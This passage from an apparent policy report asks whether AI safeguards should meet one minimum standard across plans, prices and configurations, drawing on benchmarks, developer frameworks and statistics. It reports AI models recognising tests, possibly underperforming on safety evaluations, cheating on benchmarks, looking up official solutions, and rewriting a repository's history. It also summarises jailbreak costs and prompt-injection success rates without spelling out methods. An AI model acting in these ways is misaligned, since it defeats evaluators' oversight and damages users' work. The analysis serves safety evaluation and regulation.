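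None of the three benchmarks compares a free plan with a paid plan for the same model. The researchers tested the commercial models through APIs, so their results don't cover filters that a company adds only to its consumer app. To isolate the effect of a plan, a tester would need to send the same requests through free and paid accounts and check that both used the same model.

### Safeguards that depend on capability

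Developers' safety frameworks mostly base safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. A free version of a highly capable model therefore needs safeguards just as a paid version does. But "sufficiently minimised" is a judgement about risk, so OpenAI could use different filters on different plans if it considered each adequate.

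A small model that stays below a threshold can have fewer safeguards under the same policy. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its ASL-2 standard because, it said, the model posed only limited chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 came under ASL-3, which adds stronger protection against help with those weapons.

Despite having fewer safeguards, Haiku took no harmful action on ordinary requests in any of its trials in the Lumen-bench comparison. It was also in the premium tier, at $4 per million tokens, so small models are not necessarily cheap. A capability-scaled floor would permit a small model to have fewer safeguards, provided that the developer had measured its capabilities properly.

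Safety tests can miss a problem with cheap configurations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes three early policies that called for tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. Such tests are sensible for finding out how much damage a model could do, and they favour high effort, good tools and plenty of tokens. But when testing safeguards, testers have to look for the settings where the safeguards are weakest, which for the gpt-oss models meant low effort.

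The threshold can also be an amount of training computation. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework relies on legal compute thresholds, unlike the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Capability and compute thresholds do not depend on price, but a small, cheap model is more likely to fall below both.

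OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from 18 November 2026, divides safeguards by the stage of a model's life: research, internal use and public release. It lists four kinds: model alignment, sandboxes (isolated environments), safeguards that block, and monitoring. For public release, the stated aim is to protect against misuse and misalignment "at scale". That aim gives no reason to neglect free users, who may make up most of the traffic, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to identical protection on every plan.

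One measure from the same statement shows how a company could give every configuration the same protection. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI built a system called Control Room that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI put it in the infrastructure that runs the models so that it wouldn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. The reported system covers research, but a filter or monitor built into the same layer of customer services would cover cheap and expensive configurations alike, unless someone deliberately exempted one.

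### Routing by subject and access by identity

A provider can also change the safeguards during a conversation. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had first selected. A user of a cheap, fast model can therefore receive an answer from a slower one because of the subject of the conversation.

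The benefit depends on how many sensitive conversations the router recognises. Let q be the share it recognises, and let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the stronger and weaker models on those conversations. The overall failure rate is

q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

In a hypothetical example, the router recognises 90 percent of sensitive conversations and sends them to the stronger model, which fails in one of every 1,000. The weaker model handles the rest and fails in one of every 100. The overall failure rate is 1.9 in 1,000, compared with 10 in 1,000 for the weaker model alone, but more than half of the failures come from the 10 percent of conversations that the router missed. A minimum standard would therefore have to require tests of the router as well as both models.

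The model that requests are routed to also needs its own test, because three of the four models Ri and colleagues tested tended to comply more with harmful requests when they could think first. A good answer to a person in distress requires more than a refusal.

Other safeguards depend on who the user is, and a user's profession or age can justify a difference that the price of their subscription cannot. A security researcher, for example, may need help with software attacks that a company would not want to give everyone. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, announced in February 2026, uses identity checks and other signs of trust to give defenders access to capabilities that OpenAI otherwise restricts. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents announced on 5 November 2026, and new protections for teenagers announced on 30 October 2026.

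Such access fits a price-neutral rule if the same conditions apply to everyone who wants it. A volunteer who maintains free software should be able to qualify on the same evidence as a bank's security team. If the only practical route is an expensive business contract, access also depends on price.

A version with fewer refusals can still meet a minimum standard if the identity check, usage limits and monitoring make up for the filter the company removed. Testers would therefore need to find out whether an unsuitable person can get access, and how quickly the company notices when an approved user starts attacking other people's systems.

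### DeepSeek's rules for downloads

For an open-weight model, the main difference in safeguards is often between the developer's own service and a copy on someone else's computer. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy under which it assesses its website and API services separately from models that people can download, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It must test a model intended for download without the online service's safeguards, because later users could run it that way.

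This directly addresses the problem of removable filters, since a model might pass when tested on DeepSeek's website only because a filter blocks its dangerous answers.

The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek assigns a model to one of three tiers in each area separately, so low risk in some areas can't offset a dangerous ability in another.

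| Model's capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Release permitted |
| Equal to or above that model | Further analysis, mitigation and approval |
| At the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

The lower boundary depends on what other companies have released. If one of them releases a more dangerous open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that previously needed special approval could qualify for simple release. One argument for this is that a second model adds little danger when people can already download a stronger one. But the comparison sets no fixed minimum, so several companies that follow it could each release a model no worse than the last and together make dangerous tools easier to find, run and adapt.

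The top tier is closer to a fixed limit, but the company decides whether it has met that limit. A Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), quotes the policy, which calls for an internally documented margin of safety. It also quotes DeepSeek's explanation that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still developing. Outsiders would need the test results to judge whether the margin was large enough.

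DeepSeek has not been known for publishing such results. When it released V3.2, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised it for apparently doing no safety testing before the release. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited one unnamed source who said the company did run internal tests of serious risks. Outsiders can't easily distinguish unpublished testing from no testing. The problem extends beyond DeepSeek. The Bulgarian report cites a count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which found published safety results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6 percent) from nine Chinese companies.

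### Grok's paywall

On 9 January 2026, the social network X responded to abuse of its AI assistant, Grok, by allowing only paying subscribers to generate and edit images through Grok's replies on X. Users had been asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in revealing clothing or sexual poses, and Grok had posted the results publicly. People could still make images without paying in the separate Grok app.

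The British government objected that the change simply turned a feature for making unlawful images into a premium service. A subscriber could still send the same photograph and request, and the woman in the picture suffered the same harm whether or not the user paid X.

X changed course within a week, announcing on 14 January that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. It kept image generation on the account behind the paywall, describing this as an additional layer that would help hold abusers accountable. The block addresses the harmful output directly, at least in the part of the service it covers, while the paywall only changes who can request it.

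X's point about accountability has some merit. A subscription usually leaves a payment record that can link an account to a person, and the risk of being traced by the police will deter some people from committing a crime. A fee also makes it more expensive to open new accounts after a ban. But a payment record doesn't block the first abusive image, and it helps only if someone reports the abuse, the company keeps and shares the record, and the authorities act on it. People can also hide their identity by using stolen cards or borrowed accounts.

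A paywall can also reduce the number of harmful outputs while leaving the service just as dangerous per request. In the invented provider's Economy service, 50 million requests a day produce 300 serious failures, or 6 per million. Suppose the provider starts charging much more and only 5 percent of the requests remain. If the remaining users are typical, there will be 15 failures a day, which is still 6 per million. A limit on the failure rate would not reflect this large drop in total harm.

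The remaining users may not be typical. If people who want the harmful output are more willing than others to pay, so that a fifth of the failures remain, the service will produce 60 failures a day in 2.5 million requests. That rate, 24 per million, is four times the original. Before treating payment as a safeguard, X would therefore have needed to measure whether the fee deters abusers more than ordinary users.

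## In what terms can a minimum standard be written?

X's paywall could stay within a limit on the number of abusive images but exceed a limit on the share of requests that produce one. The writer of a minimum standard therefore has to choose what it measures. The standard could require particular safeguards, set a required test result, limit risk, or require every configuration to be at least as safe as a chosen reference. The table gives an invented rule of each kind for the provider of Standard and Economy.

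| Form of standard | Sample rule for every configuration | What the provider must show |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Run an input filter, an output filter and account monitoring | Records showing that all three are running |
| Required performance | Refuse at least 99% of a set list of harmful requests and answer at least 95% of a list of legitimate ones | Test results for each configuration |
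| Limit on risk | Cause no more than 5 serious failures per million requests | An estimate of the failure rate in real use |
| Comparison with a reference | Fail no more often than Standard does | Results for both configurations on the same requests |

### Required safeguards

A list of safeguards is the easiest standard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a filter is running without estimating how much harm it prevents, and a provider knows what to install before it launches a service.

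Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards against biological misuse by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). One function is to limit what a model learns in training. The Forum makes no claim about which combination is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new methods of attack. A regulator who fixed a list now would be partly guessing, and could force providers to keep a filter after someone had invented a better method.

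A provider can also install a safeguard that does very little. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, AI Lab Watch's 2025 review of developers' reports, criticizes xAI for claiming to have "deployed filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked. The filters may have been good, but they would have met a rule that required only a filter even if they weren't. Economy could meet the sample rule with filters and monitoring that together prevent one serious failure in a thousand, which would reduce its failures from 300 a day to an average of 299.7.

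### Required performance in tests

A performance standard sets a result and lets the provider choose how to reach it. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, published one for protection against deliberate misuse. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards defines a set of known attacks that the most capable models should withstand. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the standard relies entirely on defences that other developers already use in their products. A developer that fails it therefore can't easily argue that it is impossible to meet.

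FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards. A *jailbreak* is any technique that gets past those safeguards. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions, then calculated what it would cost someone with their toolkit to find a universal jailbreak for each model.

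| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The highest figure is at least 240 times the lowest. The true spread could be larger, because $14,000 is the estimated minimum an attacker would have to spend on the two strongest models. The figures also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it assumed real expertise. Using a jailbreak can also cost less than finding one, because whoever finds a reusable method can share it for free.

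FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that meeting its standard "does not guarantee a secure model", whereas failing shows that the safeguards fall short of the current state of the art. The researchers tested a sample of attacks and plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. A model that passes version 1.0 could therefore fail a later version without having changed.

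A standard based on what competitors already do may also be too low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would still have scored only 54 percent. These scores measure written commitments, not how well the safeguards work.

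Whether a model passes can depend on how failure is defined. Under FAR.AI's definition, an attack that succeeded on 70 percent of the requests in a domain would not be universal, so a model with no universal jailbreak could still give dangerous help often. Other testers may set a different threshold. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, notes that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. A legal pass mark would need a standard definition, because otherwise a provider could pass by choosing a lenient tester.

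A test can also be unfair to some providers. Some test prompts are repeatedly adjusted to defeat a particular model, which puts that model at a disadvantage if it is later tested, so MLCommons excludes such models. But the team had also used one model it tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, to compare attack settings, so that model's result may look worse than it should. For the next version, the team will check candidates against a list of models it used to build or judge the test.

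A provider could pass a safety test by making its model refuse too many requests, so the FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs gives each model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. The sample rule in the table has two pass marks for the same reason. The provider could also train the model on the test questions, which would improve its score without making it much safer on anything else. FORTRESS also uses private questions, which make this harder.

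A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of safe behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the newer model behaves worse in ordinary use.

Safety still varied widely between models in December 2026, when the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who planted malicious instructions in material the model read succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Another benchmark measured how often models cheat by getting a good score without doing the task. Google's Gemini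 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8 percent. A standard with one pass mark could fail to catch a model that resists one kind of failure but is prone to another.

FAR.AI tested flagship models, so its results don't cover their cheaper versions, but its argument for a minimum standard applies to those versions too. An attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on whichever capable model within reach has the weakest safeguards. If a cheap configuration has much the same dangerous knowledge as the flagship but weaker safeguards, attackers have a reason to choose it.

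### GovAI's proposal for biological misuse

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, has proposed a way to make such tests comparable. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the rate at which they block harmless prompts.
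2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, because the same model may have different safeguards on different access tiers and platforms.
4. Specify how the required safeguards become stronger as the model gives more help with biological misuse, even within one capability tier.
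5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Create trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight if those programmes relax the restrictions on the model.

The third recommendation comes closest to a minimum standard for every configuration. Under it, a developer could no longer test a model in its best-protected form and apply the result to every plan. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which describes a group's work on biological risks from AI, similarly distinguishes between evaluations of the underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on what people can do. A result for one of these doesn't necessarily support a conclusion about another.

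Most of the seven recommendations concern reporting and set no pass mark. A provider could follow the first three and report that Economy's safeguards are poor. GovAI also outlines how evaluators might combine results for filters, access controls, monitoring and other measures into overall "safeguard levels", which a regulator could then require. But a combined level could allow excellent monitoring to compensate for a useless filter. Sometimes that would be reasonable, for example when a vetted researcher needs fewer restrictions, but in other cases it would hide a serious weakness.

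A regulator could instead require a minimum on every measure. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A high-risk deployment would be approved only if all five scores reached the minimum for its jurisdiction and field of use. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the minimum. The proposal is untested, and its definition of the risk score needs correcting. Saparning defines the score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a higher score should mean more danger, but approval requires a high one.

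### A limit on risk

The amount of harm a service does depends on how many people use it as well as how often it fails. Over a given period,

expected harm = N × p × L,

where N is the number of requests, p is the probability that a request leads to a serious failure, and L is the average loss per failure. In the invented case, suppose that each serious failure causes a loss of $1,000.

| | Requests per day | Failures per million requests | Failures per day | Expected loss per day |
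|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 million | 2 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Economy | 50 million | 6 | 300 | $300,000 |
| Economy after improvement | 50 million | 2 | 100 | $100,000 |

Economy fails a limit of 5 serious failures per million requests. If the provider reduces Economy's rate to 2 per million, it passes and is as safe per request as Standard. It still causes 100 serious failures a day, ten times as many as Standard, because it handles ten times as many requests. A per-request limit gives users of both services the same protection, but it does not cap total harm.

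A regulator could add a cap of, say, 50 failures a day for each service. The improved Economy would then have to halve its failure rate again, to 1 per million. But such a cap can penalise a good service for being popular. If all of the original Economy's customers moved to Standard, Standard would exceed the cap, even though the provider's total failures would fall from 310 to 110 a day.

A provider could meet either limit without preventing any failures. To meet the cap, it could sell the original Economy under ten names, each with 5 million requests and 30 failures a day. To meet the per-request limit, it could send 10 million automatic greetings a day through the model and count them as requests. The 300 failures would then be spread over 60 million requests, or exactly 5 per million. A workable rule would have to define a request carefully and count the same service sold under different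 names as one.

The main advantage of a risk limit is that it applies directly to harm, which the number of filters or a test score can only indicate. The main difficulty is that the provider must estimate the risk from rare failures in real use. The provider might have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an example for safeguards against misuse in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

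Expected harm can also hide the difference between common accidents and rare disasters. A million failures that cost $1,000 each have the same expected loss as one failure that costs $1 billion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes limits defined by one or more pairs of likelihood and severity values. With several pairs, a regulator can set a much lower probability limit for the worst outcomes. The paper also cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

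### Proposed limits for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits of this kind by defining the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The following year, Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 published policies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition that an outsider could measure.

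Researchers' proposals also mostly use words rather than numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature for planning or carrying out an attack. For deception, it crosses the threshold if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. For economic disruption, the threshold is the ability to displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups of people with no means to live.

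Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as more than detectable, and suggest that a 10 percent improvement in something like accuracy could be detectable without being significant. Elsewhere they leave the numbers for a regulator to fill in. Their sample threshold for misinformation refers to an increase in reach of x percent and an engagement level of y percent. They say that they don't draw explicit red lines.

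The few numbers in the recommendations are guides for measurement and safety margins. For discrimination, a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between the outcomes of different groups usually indicates little disparity, provided that evaluators also check people who belong to more than one group. For open-weight models, developers could set a weapons threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert, to leave a margin for error. None of these figures is a limit on the deaths or damage per year that society should accept from an AI service.

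The toxicity threshold is strict if taken literally. A model crosses it by complying with requests to generate illegal toxic content, and the threshold doesn't specify how often. A service with Economy's traffic would probably produce at least one such output eventually, even with excellent safeguards. A regulator would have to add a permitted rate or decide that a single case is enough to stop the service.

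Raman and colleagues, writing in early 2025, also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards because users could easily defeat nearly all of them. Such a threshold depends only on what the model can do without safeguards, so adding a better filter to one plan can't make that plan acceptable. FAR.AI's later results weaken this argument for hosted models, since two of the four it tested withstood every attack it ran. The argument remains strong for downloadable models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

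Some people want to prohibit certain AI capabilities or uses outright rather than set a tolerable level of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares these AI red lines with the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat certain risks as unacceptable however well they are managed. A prohibition avoids arguments about what probability of harm is tolerable, but it must still clearly describe the forbidden capability or use. Raman and colleagues want that description to be precise enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion.

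### No less safe than a reference

A comparative standard requires the provider to show only that a new or cheaper configuration is no worse than one already in use, so nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms. This suits changes such as quantisation, where the original model is an obvious reference.

The effect of a relative standard depends on the service used as the reference. Suppose the provider may sell Economy only if it fails no more often than Standard. The provider could improve Economy, or it could remove safeguards from Standard until both services have 6 failures per million. The second option would let Economy pass, but it would raise the provider's total from 310 to 330 serious failures a day.

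Developers often describe a model's *marginal risk*, which is the difference between its risk and a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, and human performance is only one of them. The same model could appear to add a lot of risk compared with a web search and almost none compared with a competitor's model.

Comparisons with other models can also lower the standard over time. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could happen across the industry, since several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Raman and colleagues call the practice a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw. The lower boundary in DeepSeek's release policy has the same weakness. Even a small tolerance for measurement error can add up. If each new version may fail 10 percent more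 often than the last, the eighth new version could fail more than twice as often as the original.

A rule could prevent this drift by naming one version of Standard, with a recorded failure rate, and requiring every later configuration to match it. In practice that would be an absolute limit, and regulators would still have to decide whether that version was safe enough.

Some comparisons do not measure overall safety. The "Resilience Gap" in MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* is the difference between a system's results in ordinary use and its results under attack. In an invented example, one system gives safe answers 99 percent of the time in ordinary use and 85 percent under attack, a gap of 14 points. Another scores 60 and 55 percent, a gap of 5 points, but is much less safe in both conditions. A minimum standard based on this gap would also need a minimum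 for ordinary use.

### One level for all systems, or a floor that rises with capability?

All four forms can set one level for every system or demand more of systems that could do more harm. Under the expected-harm formula, a fixed limit on expected loss permits fewer failures when each failure does more harm. Suppose a regulator accepts an expected loss of half a cent per request. If each serious failure costs $1,000, the permitted failure rate is $0.005 ÷ $1,000, or 1 in 200,000. If a more capable model's failures cost $100,000 each, the permitted rate falls to 1 in 20 million.

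With a single limit of 5 per million, the more capable model could cause an expected loss of 50 cents per request, a hundred times the intended amount. A single limit of 1 in 20 million would hold the furniture shop's assistant to a standard meant for a far more dangerous system. A capability-scaled floor avoids both problems, but someone has to measure capability correctly.

Stelling and colleagues describe the usual structure as a set of "if-then" pairs. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness. Each pair should rest on an analysis of why the remaining risk would be acceptable, and the developer should pause if it can't meet the safeguard requirement.

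Evaluators would need two kinds of test to apply such a rule. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a version of the model that refuses nothing, to find out what it can do, and then testing the model with its safeguards in place. Evaluators can reach four different conclusions, depending on the combination of results.

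| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Likely safe as a hosted service or a download | May be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as a restricted hosted service, but not as a download | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

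A model that often complies with harmful requests could therefore be acceptable if it lacks dangerous capabilities, while another could be too dangerous to offer for download even if it nearly always refuses. The first test, which measures capability, is also the one that a provider has an incentive to do badly. If the provider underestimates the model's capability, a lower minimum standard applies, and the provider saves money without making anyone safer.

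The model itself could cause the same error by underperforming when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz raised this possibility about GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, after some of their scores on biological tests fell slightly. He offered no evidence that it had happened, and said he was prompted more by a general worry about such behaviour than by the scores.

Capability can also differ from one risk to another. OpenAI placed both models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for biological and chemical risks, but only Astra reached "High" for AI self-improvement. A floor that scales with capability could therefore require the same protection against cyberattacks for both models, but different protection against risks from self-improvement.

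Wide tiers also mean that a model just below a boundary may need far fewer safeguards than one just above it, although their abilities are nearly the same. A developer might therefore design a model to stay just below the boundary. GovAI's fourth recommendation would reduce this incentive by making the requirements rise within each tier.

### Do the proposals mention price?

The dollar figures in FAR.AI's announcement are the costs of defeating safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention what customers pay, although it suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. GovAI's summary refers to "access tiers", which could include free and paid plans, but it doesn't discuss price. In Saparning's proposal, the minimum scores depend on the jurisdiction and the field of use. All three could therefore serve as price-neutral rules, though none states that a cheap service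 must meet the same standard as an expensive one.

Raman and colleagues want safety margins to account for how affordable and accessible AI models are becoming, and they list the number of users among the factors that can affect the likelihood of harm. By this reasoning, a low price could call for a stricter standard, because more people, including more attackers, can use the service. They also hold that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, so their most serious thresholds would apply regardless of cost. Below those thresholds, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits.

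An explicit trade between money and a minimum appears in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), a study of software that chooses among competing hosts of open-weight models. It measures the loss from a routing policy as

loss = serving cost + λ × number of answers below the floor,

where λ is the amount, in dollars, that the customer would pay to avoid one such answer. In one comparison, a routing policy called FACET cost $1,583 and produced 257 answers below the floor. If avoiding each of them is worth $1, the total loss is $1,840. If it is worth $10, the loss is $4,153, and a more expensive policy with fewer bad answers becomes more attractive.

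A customer using this formula can accept any number of answers below the "floor" if the savings are large enough, so the floor isn't a minimum standard in the regulatory sense. The customer also chooses λ, and may give no weight to harm to other people. A regulator could set λ as a charge for each failure, which would make failures more expensive without forbidding them. A binding minimum would prohibit the sale of any configuration that exceeded the permitted failure rate, however much money it saved.

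## How could anyone show that every configuration meets the minimum?

A regulator can forbid configurations that fail too often only if someone can measure how often they fail. Serious failures are rare, so measuring their rate takes a very large number of trials. The tester must also check that the tested configuration is the one customers get.

### How many trials?

Suppose each trial of a configuration has the same probability p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when

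p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of n trials therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. To show a rate below 5 per million, a tester needs 3 ÷ 0.000005, or 600,000, clean trials.

A service that meets the limit can easily fail this test. The invented provider's Standard service has 2 serious failures per million requests, so it has only a 30 percent chance of completing 600,000 trials without one. A fairer test would use about 2.4 million trials and allow up to six failures. The upper bound would still be 5 per million, and Standard would pass about 80 percent of the time.

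Suppose the provider offers three models, four effort levels, two precisions, two filter settings and five sets of tools. These make 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 240 configurations. Testing each one separately with 600,000 trials would take 144 million trials, more than Standard and Economy together handle in two days. Running more tests also produces more wrong results. If all 240 configurations had a failure rate just above the limit, about 12 of them would pass by chance.

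A tester can run far fewer trials by concentrating on dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and all serious failures come from those requests, a limit of 5 serious failures per million requests equals a limit of 5 per 1,000 dangerous requests. Testing against that limit takes 600 trials per configuration without a serious failure. But the tester has to know how common dangerous requests are. If they become ten times as common, the test needs 6,000 such trials.

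Testing only dangerous requests is enough only if ordinary requests are also harmless, which is doubtful for agents. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository. At maximum effort it rewrote the repository's history and removed a record it should have kept, while its run at lower effort passed. A test limited to dangerous requests would not include this job.

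### Testing fewer configurations

The most obvious shortcut is to test only the least protected configuration. If it passes, the others should too, provided the tester has correctly identified the worst case. If an output filter can only block text, it is fairly safe to assume that the configuration without it is the worst case, since removing the filter shouldn't make the text less harmful. DeepSeek relies on similar logic when it tests downloadable models without its online filters.

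The assumption is much weaker for reasoning effort. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to each reply. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of the conversational attacks by 44.83 percentage points. A tester who saw only this result would choose the version without reasoning as the worst case.

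But Sun and colleagues found an undesirable behavior that became more common at higher effort. They gave GPT-5.6-sol programming tasks in an environment where the repository's history could contain the official solution. The model read that solution in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to look up answers online in 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at extra-high effort. Looking up an answer isn't a serious failure, but an agent that tries more shortcuts at higher effort may find a dangerous one.

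Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably make a configuration cheaper or simpler. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, the agent called the model 21.5 times on average with no reasoning and 5.4 times at low effort, and the runs with no reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. If each call can lead to an action, turning reasoning off gives the agent more chances to do something wrong.

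Settings can also interact, so the worst combination may not be the one that combines the settings that look worst on their own. The table gives an invented example, in serious failures per million requests.

| | No web access | Web access |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 4 | 4 |
| High effort | 2 | 9 |

A tester compares the effort levels without web access and finds that low effort is worse. They then add web access at low effort, see no change and conclude that every configuration is below the limit of 5. But high effort with web access has a rate of 9, and to find that, the tester would have to try combinations, at least of settings that could plausibly affect one another.

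Another shortcut is to group configurations that behave alike and test one from each group. If the two precisions proved equivalent and the five tool sets fell into two groups, only 48 of the 240 configurations would need testing, which would take 28.8 million trials. But equivalence is hard to prove. Kadadekar's test of shared batches could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, or 47,000 per million, which is more than 9,000 times the limit in the example.

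Engineers can sometimes avoid the statistical problem by making the calculations identical, as with the batch-independent setting that Kadadekar tested. Two configurations that always produce the same text from the same input are equally safe, but few other cost-saving measures are so easy to check.

A test on one host can be a poor guide to how a model behaves on others, even though customers expect it to behave the same way everywhere. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes strict standards for making its models equivalent on three kinds of chip. Yet a fault in August 2025 sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long texts. At the worst hour, it affected 16 percent of requests for that model. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. Another fault gave wrong results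 only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The faults lowered the quality of answers, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as safety failures.

A paired comparison tests a new configuration against one that has already passed. The tester sends the same requests to both and counts those on which only the new one fails. This removes much of the variation caused by different requests, but detecting rare failures still takes many requests. If Standard is known to fail twice per million requests, a new version may add at most 3 failures per million. Ruling out a larger increase takes about a million pairs with no new failure.

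To save trials, the tester must use difficult requests on which failures are common, and assume that a configuration no worse on these is also no worse in ordinary use. Conley and Chang's results give reason for caution about this assumption, although they compare different models and not two settings of one model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro resisted single-prompt attacks better than Amazon's Nova Lite, but Nova Lite better resisted attacks spread over a conversation. A paired test with only one kind of attack could therefore misidentify the safer configuration.

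Live use provides far more trials than any laboratory. Economy handles 600,000 requests in about 17 minutes. To limit the harm, a provider could first give a new configuration to 1 percent of its users. But the provider has to notice the failures. If it detects only one in ten serious failures, 600,000 requests without a detected failure show only that the true rate of serious failures is probably below 50 per million.

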